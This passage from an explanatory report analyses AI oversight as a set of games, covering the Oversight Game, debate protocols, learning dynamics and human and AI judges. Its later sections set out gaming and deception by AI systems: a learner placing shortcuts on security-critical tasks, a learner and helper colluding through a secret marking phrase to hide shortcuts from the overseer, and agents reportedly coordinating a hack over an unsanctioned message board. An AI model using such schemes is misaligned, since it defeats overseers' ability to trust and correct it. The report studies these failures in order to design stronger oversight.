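| AI asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

It is an equilibrium for the AI to ask and the human to oversee, but also for the AI to play and the human to trust. In the second case, the AI would lose 0.1 by asking while the human trusts, and the human would lose 0.1 by overseeing while the AI plays. The same reasoning applies to the full game. If the AI always plays and the human always trusts, neither can prevent an unsafe action alone, so their policies are an equilibrium however many unsafe actions follow.

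A larger penalty doesn't remove this equilibrium. With a penalty of 5,000, playing and trusting would be worth −5,000, and a player that changed its policy alone would get −5,000.1. *The Oversight Game* shows that a large enough penalty makes unsafe policies worse than safe ones, but in this example neither player benefits unless both change their policies.

The usual refinements don't rule out playing and trusting either. It is subgame perfect because it is an equilibrium from every state onwards. It is also trembling-hand perfect because each player strictly loses by switching alone, so very rare mistakes by the other wouldn't make switching worthwhile.

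The safe equilibrium may still be much easier to reach. If the human oversees with probability above 0.1 / 50, or 0.2%, the AI does better by asking at the risky step. Two players that start by choosing at random are far above this threshold, but an assistant that almost never asks, paired with a user who almost never oversees, could start below it.

### What the experiments tested

The gridworld experiment began with players that intervened about half the time. A base agent had learned an efficient route across a 10 × 12 grid. The experimenters then put lava at three places on the route and left the agent's policy fixed. Two new policies learned when to ask and when to oversee. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random.

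The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training iterations, and both players' intervention rates settled at 28.2%. The agent still reached the goal. The overseer could therefore be worse at the task than the agent, as long as it recognised danger reliably.

A second experiment used 144 tasks adapted from ToolEmu, a collection of scenarios in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email or payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to place a first trade on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, without saying how much to trade or whether to buy or sell. The experimenters trained two versions of a language model with about 30 billion parameters, one as the AI and the other as the human. Averaged over ten training runs, the results on 30 held-out tasks were as follows:

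| Type of step | AI asks | Simulated human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe | 3.9% | 2.7% |

These are good results on coordination, but no people took part. The experimenters also built the tasks so that asking and overseeing together always led to a safe next step, whereas real overseers can look at a proposed action and approve it by mistake.

In practice, the AI and the human may not have exactly the same reward. *The Oversight Game* also covers the case where each player's reward is a shared part plus a private part of at most κ per step. If the AI gains by acting alone in one state, the human can lose at most 4κ / (1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, this limit is 40, nearly the full penalty for an unsafe action in the gridworld. Small conflicts can therefore make the guarantee very weak over long tasks, although the actual loss may be much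 smaller than the limit. In another gridworld experiment, where the two players had different costs, the violation rate still fell to zero.

### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate makes the opposite assumption, that whatever one AI system gains, its rival loses. In a two-player zero-sum game like this, each player gets the same expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium, so the players can't get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for both. If an honest debater can guarantee that payoff, and lying earns less against a rival that responds well, then neither debater lies in any equilibrium.

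In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) define a debate protocol as successful if *every* equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. *The Oversight Game* would not meet an equivalent standard, because its model has an unsafe equilibrium as well as a safe one.

In a *recursive* debate, the debaters repeatedly break a claim into smaller ones. Suppose one AI submits a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the calculation, the reviewer disputes a call to a library, and the coder cites the documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. A human can check that last point without understanding the rest of the code.

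The original 2018 theory of debate assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters have limits, which creates the *obfuscated arguments problem* that Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that nobody can find the faulty one. If a claim rests on 100 subclaims, one of which is false, the honest debater may know that an error exists but have to guess where, with a 1% chance of being right. Obfuscation arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

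One way to avoid this problem is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check. The honest side can then win efficiently, but the coder would have to document every detail of the program, which gives up the main advantage of recursive debate.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion and change what the second debater has to do. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

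In the example with 100 subclaims, Bob no longer has to find the false one and can give each a probability of 99%. If Alice doesn't know which one is false either, she can't point to a wrong probability, and Bob wins if neither player can locate a flaw. The proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, without using much more computation than she does.

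The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. If a conclusion requires all 100 subclaims to be true, lowering each probability from 100% to 99% could overturn it. Alice can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. A coder, for example, would need enough tests that the evidence would remain convincing even if any one test were doubtful. Honest provers need stability to be sure of winning, but honest estimators can defeat false claims without it.

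An earlier preprint of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error by using the probability of each subclaim taken by itself.

The guarantee against dishonest provers is also limited because it uses a Stackelberg equilibrium in which Alice leads and Bob follows, whereas the verifier leads in Neural Interactive Proofs. For every strategy Alice might commit to, Bob has a strategy that can beat her if she is dishonest, but it depends on hers. The proof constructs Bob's strategy by playing Alice repeatedly against herself, so if she later changes her strategy, Bob may have to change his too.

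The guarantee also holds only on average over a set of questions. A prover could be honest on almost all of them and wrong on a small fraction. This could be a serious problem for a company if that fraction included its security-critical code.

### A debate protocol with stronger guarantees

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, remove both limits for the same class of stable problems. Their protocol works as follows:

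1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which are true. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, must turn these answers into her original conclusion.
2. Bob checks how easily errors in her answers could change that conclusion. If it is too sensitive to them, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the rule and her answers.
4. The debate repeats on that subclaim. After a fixed number of levels, a human judges the last one.

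Suppose a statistical assumption is justified if a majority of the published papers on it are correct and support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the assumption isn't justified, the true share is at most half, so she has misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a paper at random from the two thirds she counted as support, without knowing which ones are bad, and it will be a misreported one with probability at least (1/6) / (2/3) = ¼.

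If she instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob's chance of finding it is only 1 in 50. *Fractional block sensitivity*, ρ, measures this difference. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, chosen so that any set of answers whose reversal would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights under this condition. It is 4 when two thirds of the papers support the claim, 50 when 50 out of 99 do, and n when a conclusion needs all n of its subclaims to be true.

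Bob picks subclaims in proportion to these weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her false answers would change it, so those answers have a total weight of at least 1 out of ρ. Bob therefore picks one of them with a probability of at least 1/ρ. After d levels, Alice loses with a probability of at least

(1/ρ)ᵈ.

With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this probability is 1 in 64. An honest Alice with a suitable argument never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her claim if she loses even once. With 293 repetitions, the judge rejects a false claim with probability 99%. Each repetition needs at most one human judgement. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the whole argument would need 99³, or nearly a million, human judgements.

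This guarantee is *worst-case*: it holds for each question separately. It also uses *dominant strategies*, which are best whatever the other player does. Alice can always win by being honest when her claim is true and she has a suitable argument. Bob can follow the same procedure against every Alice. His side of the claim depends on the repetitions, because in a single debate a Bob who happened to know where the lie was could do much better than one who picked at random.

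They also matter if honesty takes effort. In the checking game, a shortcut stops being worthwhile only when the chance of getting caught is above 40%. If Alice had the learner's payoffs and the minimum chance of getting caught was 1 in 64 per debate, one debate might not deter her, and the overseer would need 33 debates to be sure of deterring her. The theorem compares chances of winning and doesn't include effort.

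If checking also took effort for Bob and Alice was always honest, he would do better to stop checking, just as the helper does in the checking game. But Bob's procedure requires only the agreed rule, a calculation and a random choice, so the overseer could run it as a fixed program. The overseer could then commit to checking without relying on another AI's incentives.

Li and colleagues also show that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and each final question requires a separate human judgement, a checker that is right with probability 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ judgements. To be right 90% of the time in the example with three levels, it needs at least 52. If all 99 subclaims had to be true at every step, it would need more than 776,000. Some correct arguments are therefore too fragile to check with few human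 judgements, at least when the checker can only ask for those judgements and can't look at how people reach them.

Both debate protocols treat the human's final judgements as correct by definition. If people mistake hard-coded answers for real solutions, the debaters may reach a question that the human gets wrong, and the proof does not guard against that error.

### Which proofs are about causal games

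None of these theorems is about a causal game with several players.

| Source | Type of model | Condition for the result | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and Everitt | Causal influence diagram with one player | Obedience, vigilance and caution | No harm to the human on average |
| *The Oversight Game* | Markov game | Shared reward; players consider only safe changes of policy | An equilibrium with no unsafe actions and the least oversight |
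| Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Zero-sum game with limits on computation | Stackelberg equilibrium led by the prover | Correct answers to almost all questions |
| Li and colleagues | Protocol with limits on computation | Dominant strategies | A high chance of rejecting each false claim, after enough repetitions |

The shutdown model is the closest, since its arrows are already causal. Adding the human as a player is easy, but the existing incentive tests might then miss something. Carey points out that if one player observes and responds to another's policy, the policies can influence each other along paths missing from the original graph. He leaves the full analysis of several players to future work.

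In a diagram of *The Oversight Game*, the current state would have an information link to both players' decisions at each step, but the two decisions would not be linked to each other. The diagram would have to stop after a finite number of steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards after the first 1,000 steps carry less than 0.01% of the total weight, so it could still be a very good approximation.

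Debate is harder to translate. Its moves and rewards fit easily into a diagram, but a player in an ordinary MAID can use any decision rule, however long it would take to compute. An unlimited Bob would find the false subclaim among the 100, so the obfuscated arguments problem would disappear from the model. A mechanised game could restrict each player to decision rules that it can compute in reasonable time. The translator would then have to prove the debate theorems again for those restricted players, because the standard results on equilibria in MAIDs assume players without such limits.

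## Whether training reaches the safe equilibrium

Even if honest work is an equilibrium, training still has to reach it, and the equilibrium has to persist as the learner becomes more capable. These are the last two premises of the equilibrium argument.

### Learning can circle an equilibrium

In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability 1/2.

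Suppose each player learns by gradient ascent, continually adjusting its probability of heads in the direction that raises its own expected payoff. Let x and y be the amounts by which the two probabilities exceed one half. The first player's expected payoff is 4xy and the second's is −4xy, so x changes at a rate of 4y and y at a rate of −4x. The sum x² + y² therefore stays constant, and the players circle the equilibrium without getting any closer to it. Real training moves in steps, and each step of size h multiplies x² + y² by 1 + 16h², so the players spiral away from the equilibrium.

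*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) finds similar cycles when each probability is a function of many adjustable parameters, as in a neural network. Learning can also stop at the wrong parameter settings, where small changes no longer affect a player's behaviour.

The checking game behaves the same way. If both players use gradient ascent at the same speed, the learner's shortcut rate changes in proportion to 0.4 − q, where q is the checking rate. The checking rate changes in proportion to s − 0.2, where s is the shortcut rate. If both rates start at 40% of the work, the shortcut rate swings between 0% and 40%, and the checking rate between 20% and 60%. Undetected shortcuts vary from none to about 26% of the work and average 12%, as in equilibrium.

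The average behaviour is right, but a company normally deploys one version of a model, which could come from any point on the circle. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (2013) proves more generally that when two players have two actions each, their average payoffs approach those of some Nash equilibrium, even if their strategies never settle. The company could reproduce the average behaviour by saving many versions of the learner and picking one at random for each task. Averaging the networks' weights might not have the same effect.

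Some modified versions of gradient learning do converge in matching pennies, such as one in which each player extrapolates from its last change. But *Towards convergence to Nash equilibria in two-team zero-sum games* (2021) shows that several of them fail in a version with two players on each side. The averages can also fail to settle at a Nash equilibrium in that version. The paper's own method converges if the players start close enough to the equilibrium. A company that trains several learners against several helpers may face this harder two-team problem.

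It can also be hard to tell whether learning has finished. A common measure in zero-sum games is the *duality gap*, the total that the players could gain by switching to best responses. *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games* (2023) points out that this gap can shrink to zero while the players keep moving around a set of equilibria. This matters if the equilibria differ in safety. In the checking game with free checks, for instance, the helper's checking rate could drift between 40% and 100%, changing the chance of catching a planted shortcut.

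Learning in the checking game stops circling if only one player adapts. When the overseer fixes the checking rate at 50%, the gradient always pushes the shortcut rate down, so gradient ascent takes it to zero. Committing to a checking rate therefore makes the safe outcome both an equilibrium and easier to learn.

### Rare failures in the wrong places

Training usually stops at an *approximate equilibrium*, in which no player could gain more than a small amount by changing its policy. With the checking rate fixed at 50%, a shortcut is worth only 0.1 less to the learner than honest work. A learner that takes shortcuts on one task in a thousand therefore loses 0.0001 per task on average, and random variation in training can easily hide a difference that small.

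This limits how many shortcuts the learner takes, but not which tasks it takes them on. Suppose the learner takes a shortcut on one task in a thousand, and one task in a thousand involves security-critical code. If it takes its shortcuts at random, it will take one on security-critical code about once in a million tasks. If it takes them only on security-critical code, it will get all of that code wrong. In both cases, the learner earns the same average payoff, and an audit of 1,000 randomly chosen tasks has a 37% chance of finding no shortcuts.

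This can happen without the learner planning it. Rare kinds of task contribute little to the average reward, so training may be slow to correct errors on them. An overseer who knows which tasks are critical can audit them separately, but the learner might fail mostly in a category the overseer hasn't thought of.

### Learning through debate

The debate theorems describe how well honest debaters can do, but they don't show that debaters will learn to be honest. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept. In each round, a Proposer answers a yes-or-no question and defends its answer, while a Responder argues against it. The debaters see the judge's verdict, but never the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues count the Proposer's wrong answers, which may differ from the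 number of debates it loses.

In one example, the same question comes up repeatedly, and each time the Proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The judge always reaches the correct verdict if the Proposer uses the sound argument, but agrees with whatever the Responder says if it uses the other. The Proposer sticks with any combination that wins and tries another when it loses, so on average it loses at most 1.5 debates in total.

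Suppose the Responder always agrees with the Proposer. The Proposer has a one in four chance of starting with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. It then wins every debate and never changes either one. On average, at least a quarter of all answers are therefore wrong, even though the Proposer almost never loses.

If we judge debaters only by their worst-case losses, even a Responder that always agrees is optimal. A Proposer with a sound argument wins whatever the Responder does, so every Responder has the same worst case. Lechner and colleagues propose minimising *regret* instead, which for the Responder means not counting debates it could not have won. The Responder then does best to contradict the Proposer, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5. In general, the number of wrong answers never exceeds the two debaters' combined regret.

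The example shows that one can't infer correct answers from a low rate of lost debates without knowing how well the Responder plays. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a Responder that always agrees, because a Responder that learned from wins and losses in this example would have a reason to start contradicting an unsound Proposer.

Rivalry between debaters can also slow learning. In another constructed example, opposed debaters that minimise worst-case regret can get half of the answers wrong, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues suggest developing training methods with cooperating debaters. But their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the correct answer, and an overseer who doesn't know that answer can't directly reward them for finding it. If the overseer rewarded both debaters whenever the judge accepted an answer, both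 would gain by misleading the judge.

The most worrying result is that a single wrong verdict from the judge can lead to many mistakes by the debaters. Suppose cooperating debaters would make at most d mistakes if every verdict were right. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels themselves, the number is closer to k. With d = 20 and 100 wrong verdicts, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 2,000 mistakes instead of about 165. These are worst cases, and a real task may lead to far fewer mistakes, but a judge who is right 99% of the time doesn't guarantee that the learner will be right as often.

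### Does a critic improve the reward?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model, acting as judge, give the right reward. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle. In the debate condition, a second copy of that model acted as critic and agreed or disagreed with the solution, and both sides argued before the judge decided whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, called *consultancy*, the proposer argued alone. The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check.

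The table shows the change in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. It also shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the solution itself instead of relying on what the debaters said.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge's own checking: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
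| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The critic helped in three of the five pairings, although the first gain in the table fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers can measure both conditions before training.

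Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed almost nothing. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap in the two code pairings where Elasky and colleagues tried it.

The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. This error matters most for training because it rewards bad work. Whether such a drop changes the learner's best choice depends on the starting rate. With the checking game's payoffs, and assuming that the judge always approves honest work, a shortcut's expected payoff equals its chance of approval. Reducing that chance from 65% to 55% makes honest work the better choice, but reducing it from 90% to 80% still leaves the learner better off taking the shortcut.

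Elasky and colleagues measured the labels but didn't train a model on them. They note that an existing sketch of a safety case for debate also relies on the assumptions that training will settle on good behaviour (convergence) and that the models will try it often enough to learn it (exploration).

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent training experiments that offer some evidence. In one, by Wells and others, training debaters with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In the other, by Kenton and others, debate training reduced reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the intended task) compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. These results suggest that debate can push learning in the right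 direction, but the first shows that debaters can still learn unsafe strategies.

### How people use the help

Human overseers can misuse help as well. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged a language model's answers to hard questions about law, medicine or surgery, and the constructed language Lojban. The model was right 75% of the time, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

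In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions with two possible answers and could question the model before making a final choice. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, still below the model's own 75%. Half of them first read arguments for both answers, which helped when the model was wrong but made no significant difference overall.

The second study gave 106 people 48 questions each and about 20 minutes of online research per question. One group also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. The group with the list got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the group without it. In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answers after the research, even when those answers were wrong.

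Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight in this setting. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 75% of the time, more often than the participants in either group, but would never catch an error.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an unreliable assistant scored higher than either they or the assistant did alone. On the factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the assistant did worse. People may have done well just by answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the assistant. That strategy will become less useful as models learn more of what people know.

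Carro and colleagues found a clearer benefit from debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and the human experiments involved 507 people. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which wasn't a significant change. The debate result is encouraging because the experimenters had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic. But guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a reward based on these judges' decisions would still be very noisy. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3% accuracy.

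AI judges started higher but improved less consistently. Without any attempt to give them prior beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a statistically significant change). A helper that improves one overseer's judgements may therefore do nothing for another's, or make them worse.

### When the learner outgrows the overseer

The safe equilibrium might also disappear as models improve. Engels estimated how models' general ability affects oversight in four games. Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and separate ratings for its play as overseer and as opponent in each game. Engels fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role. The estimates are for a chain in which trusted models oversee slightly stronger models, which then oversee still stronger ones. The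 number of steps is chosen to maximise the chance that oversight succeeds at every step.

| Game | The overseer's task | Role that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret opponent among six players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
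| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | Overseer | 9.4% |

The much better figure for debate isn't directly comparable with the rest, because a judge who guesses would be right half the time, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. In Backdoor Code, the stronger models won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

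These percentages for a 400-point gap are also extrapolations, because the models in the experiments spanned only 274 points. The experiments ran from February to April 2025, and the strongest model was a version of GPT-4o. Elasky et al. and Carro et al. tested much newer models, but they measured accuracy and didn't place their results on Engels's scale, so their experiments neither confirm nor update the percentages.

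A gradual decline in the overseer's ability to catch shortcuts can suddenly change the learner's behaviour. Suppose the overseer checks 50% of the time, and a check catches only a share d of shortcuts. A shortcut is then worth 1 − 0.5d to the learner, which is less than the 0.6 it gets from honest work only if d is above 80%. If the learner improves and d falls from 81% to 79%, honest work stops being an equilibrium and a learner that adapts will always take the shortcut.

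Greater ability in the learner can also help the overseer, because honest work may become easier. If honest work lowered the learner's payoff by 0.2 instead of 0.4, checks would need to catch only 40% of shortcuts. Whether the safe equilibrium lasts depends on which changes faster, the learner's ability to escape detection or its ability to do the work properly.

A more capable learner may also find options that the diagram doesn't contain. In the checking game, giving the learner the option to hide its shortcuts completely was enough to end honest work. AISI lists as an open problem how well safety mechanisms hold up if the AI has actions that nobody anticipated. A result in economics shows that simple linear contracts are the best choice when the employer doesn't know what the worker can do. But the result assumes that no available action could severely harm the employer, and an overseer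 can't assume this about a powerful AI.

### When collusion pays

The helper might also cooperate with the learner, whereas in the cases so far it was weak or mistaken but still on the overseer's side. Engels assumed in his debate experiments that the debaters would genuinely oppose each other, but he notes that advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

A learner and a helper can both gain from a joint plan to mislead the overseer, but the plan is stable only if neither does better by breaking it. On a single task in the checking game, the obvious plan is for the learner to take a shortcut and the helper to skip the check. This plan is unstable because the helper can gain 0.8 by checking anyway.

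Over many tasks, the learner can reward the helper for ignoring most shortcuts by letting it catch some. Suppose the learner always takes shortcuts and marks a random fifth of its work with a phrase the helper recognises, and the helper checks only the marked work. The learner then averages 0.8 instead of 0.6, and the helper averages 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 instead of 0. The overseer sees the helper find shortcuts in 20% of the work, up from 8% in the original equilibrium, and might conclude that the helper has improved, even though 80% of all work now contains undetected shortcuts.

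Let δ be the weight that a player gives to its payoff on the next task relative to the current one. If breaking the plan ends it for good, the plan is stable when, for each player,

gain from breaking it once ≤ (δ / (1 − δ)) × (average payoff with the plan − average payoff without it).

The helper can gain 0.8 by checking unmarked work, and the plan is worth 0.16 per task to it, so δ, the weight a player gives the next task relative to the current one, must be at least 5/6. The learner can gain 0.6 by doing honest work on a marked task, and the plan is worth 0.2 per task to it, so δ must be at least 3/4. The plan therefore holds if δ is at least 5/6 for both players and each can tell when the other has broken the agreement.

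If training rewards each model separately for each task, δ is effectively zero and this plan fails. Rewarding the models over a long series of tasks makes it more feasible. If training gives both models the sum of their rewards, they can collude without such a bargain, because they may then act as a collective agent.

### How independent is the helper?

Developers can't assume that AI agents will stay independent just because the design is meant to isolate them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack, and Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages there. The investigators couldn't assume that their own AI helper was independent either. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying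 on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hack, because the records were too large to read by hand. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis, but weren't confident that they would have detected any.

AISI leaves open what it means for two models to be independent, and the answer probably depends on the oversight scheme. Two models that cannot communicate might still make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data. If two helpers each miss 10% of flaws, both miss the same flaw 1% of the time when their errors are statistically independent and 10% of the time when their blind spots are identical. Two models with quite different blind spots could still collude if they found a way to exchange messages.

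Collusion also bears on AISI's question of which kinds of equilibrium suit AI systems. Subgame perfection excludes promises that a player would later gain by breaking, such as the helper's promise to skip a profitable check. But AI systems may be able to show each other parts of their code or reasoning. If the helper could prove that it would skip the check, its promise would be credible, and an analysis based on subgame perfection could miss this form of collusion. This openness might also help AI systems cooperate on good work, and how much they should be able to see of each other is another of AISI's open questions. AISI also warns that AI systems may coordinate in ways people don't expect, which would make collusion harder to detect.

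Overseers have several partial remedies. The first is to use different models as learner and helper, which should reduce shared blind spots and make it harder for the models to settle on the same secret signal. Carro and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that variety helps. When copies of one model discussed a question as a panel, judges in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In panels of different models, the pattern reversed. But the judges had no incentive to collude, and models from different companies may still have learned from much of the same text.

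*Separate training* would reward each model only for its own results, without carrying rewards or memories from one task to the next. This would remove the future rewards that support the plan with the marked shortcuts. It wouldn't remove a channel that the models have already learned to use, and the developers would still have to update the helper as the learner changes. If the helper stays fixed, the learner can find out what it fails to detect, even without its cooperation.

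*Random audits* give the helper a reason to refuse the plan with the marked shortcuts. Suppose the overseer audits a random 10% of the work and subtracts 7 from the helper's payoff for each shortcut the audit finds that the helper missed. Under that plan, the helper would average 0.16 − 0.8 × 0.1 × 7 = −0.4. If it refused, it would average about −0.08 in the new equilibrium. The audits also reduce the learner's shortcut rate in that equilibrium from 20% to about 12%, because the helper has another reason to check.

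This calculation assumes that an audit always finds the shortcut, that neither model can tell which work the overseer will audit, and that the auditor isn't part of the plan. If people can't judge the work reliably, the overseer may need another AI system to audit it, and would have to establish that system's independence too.
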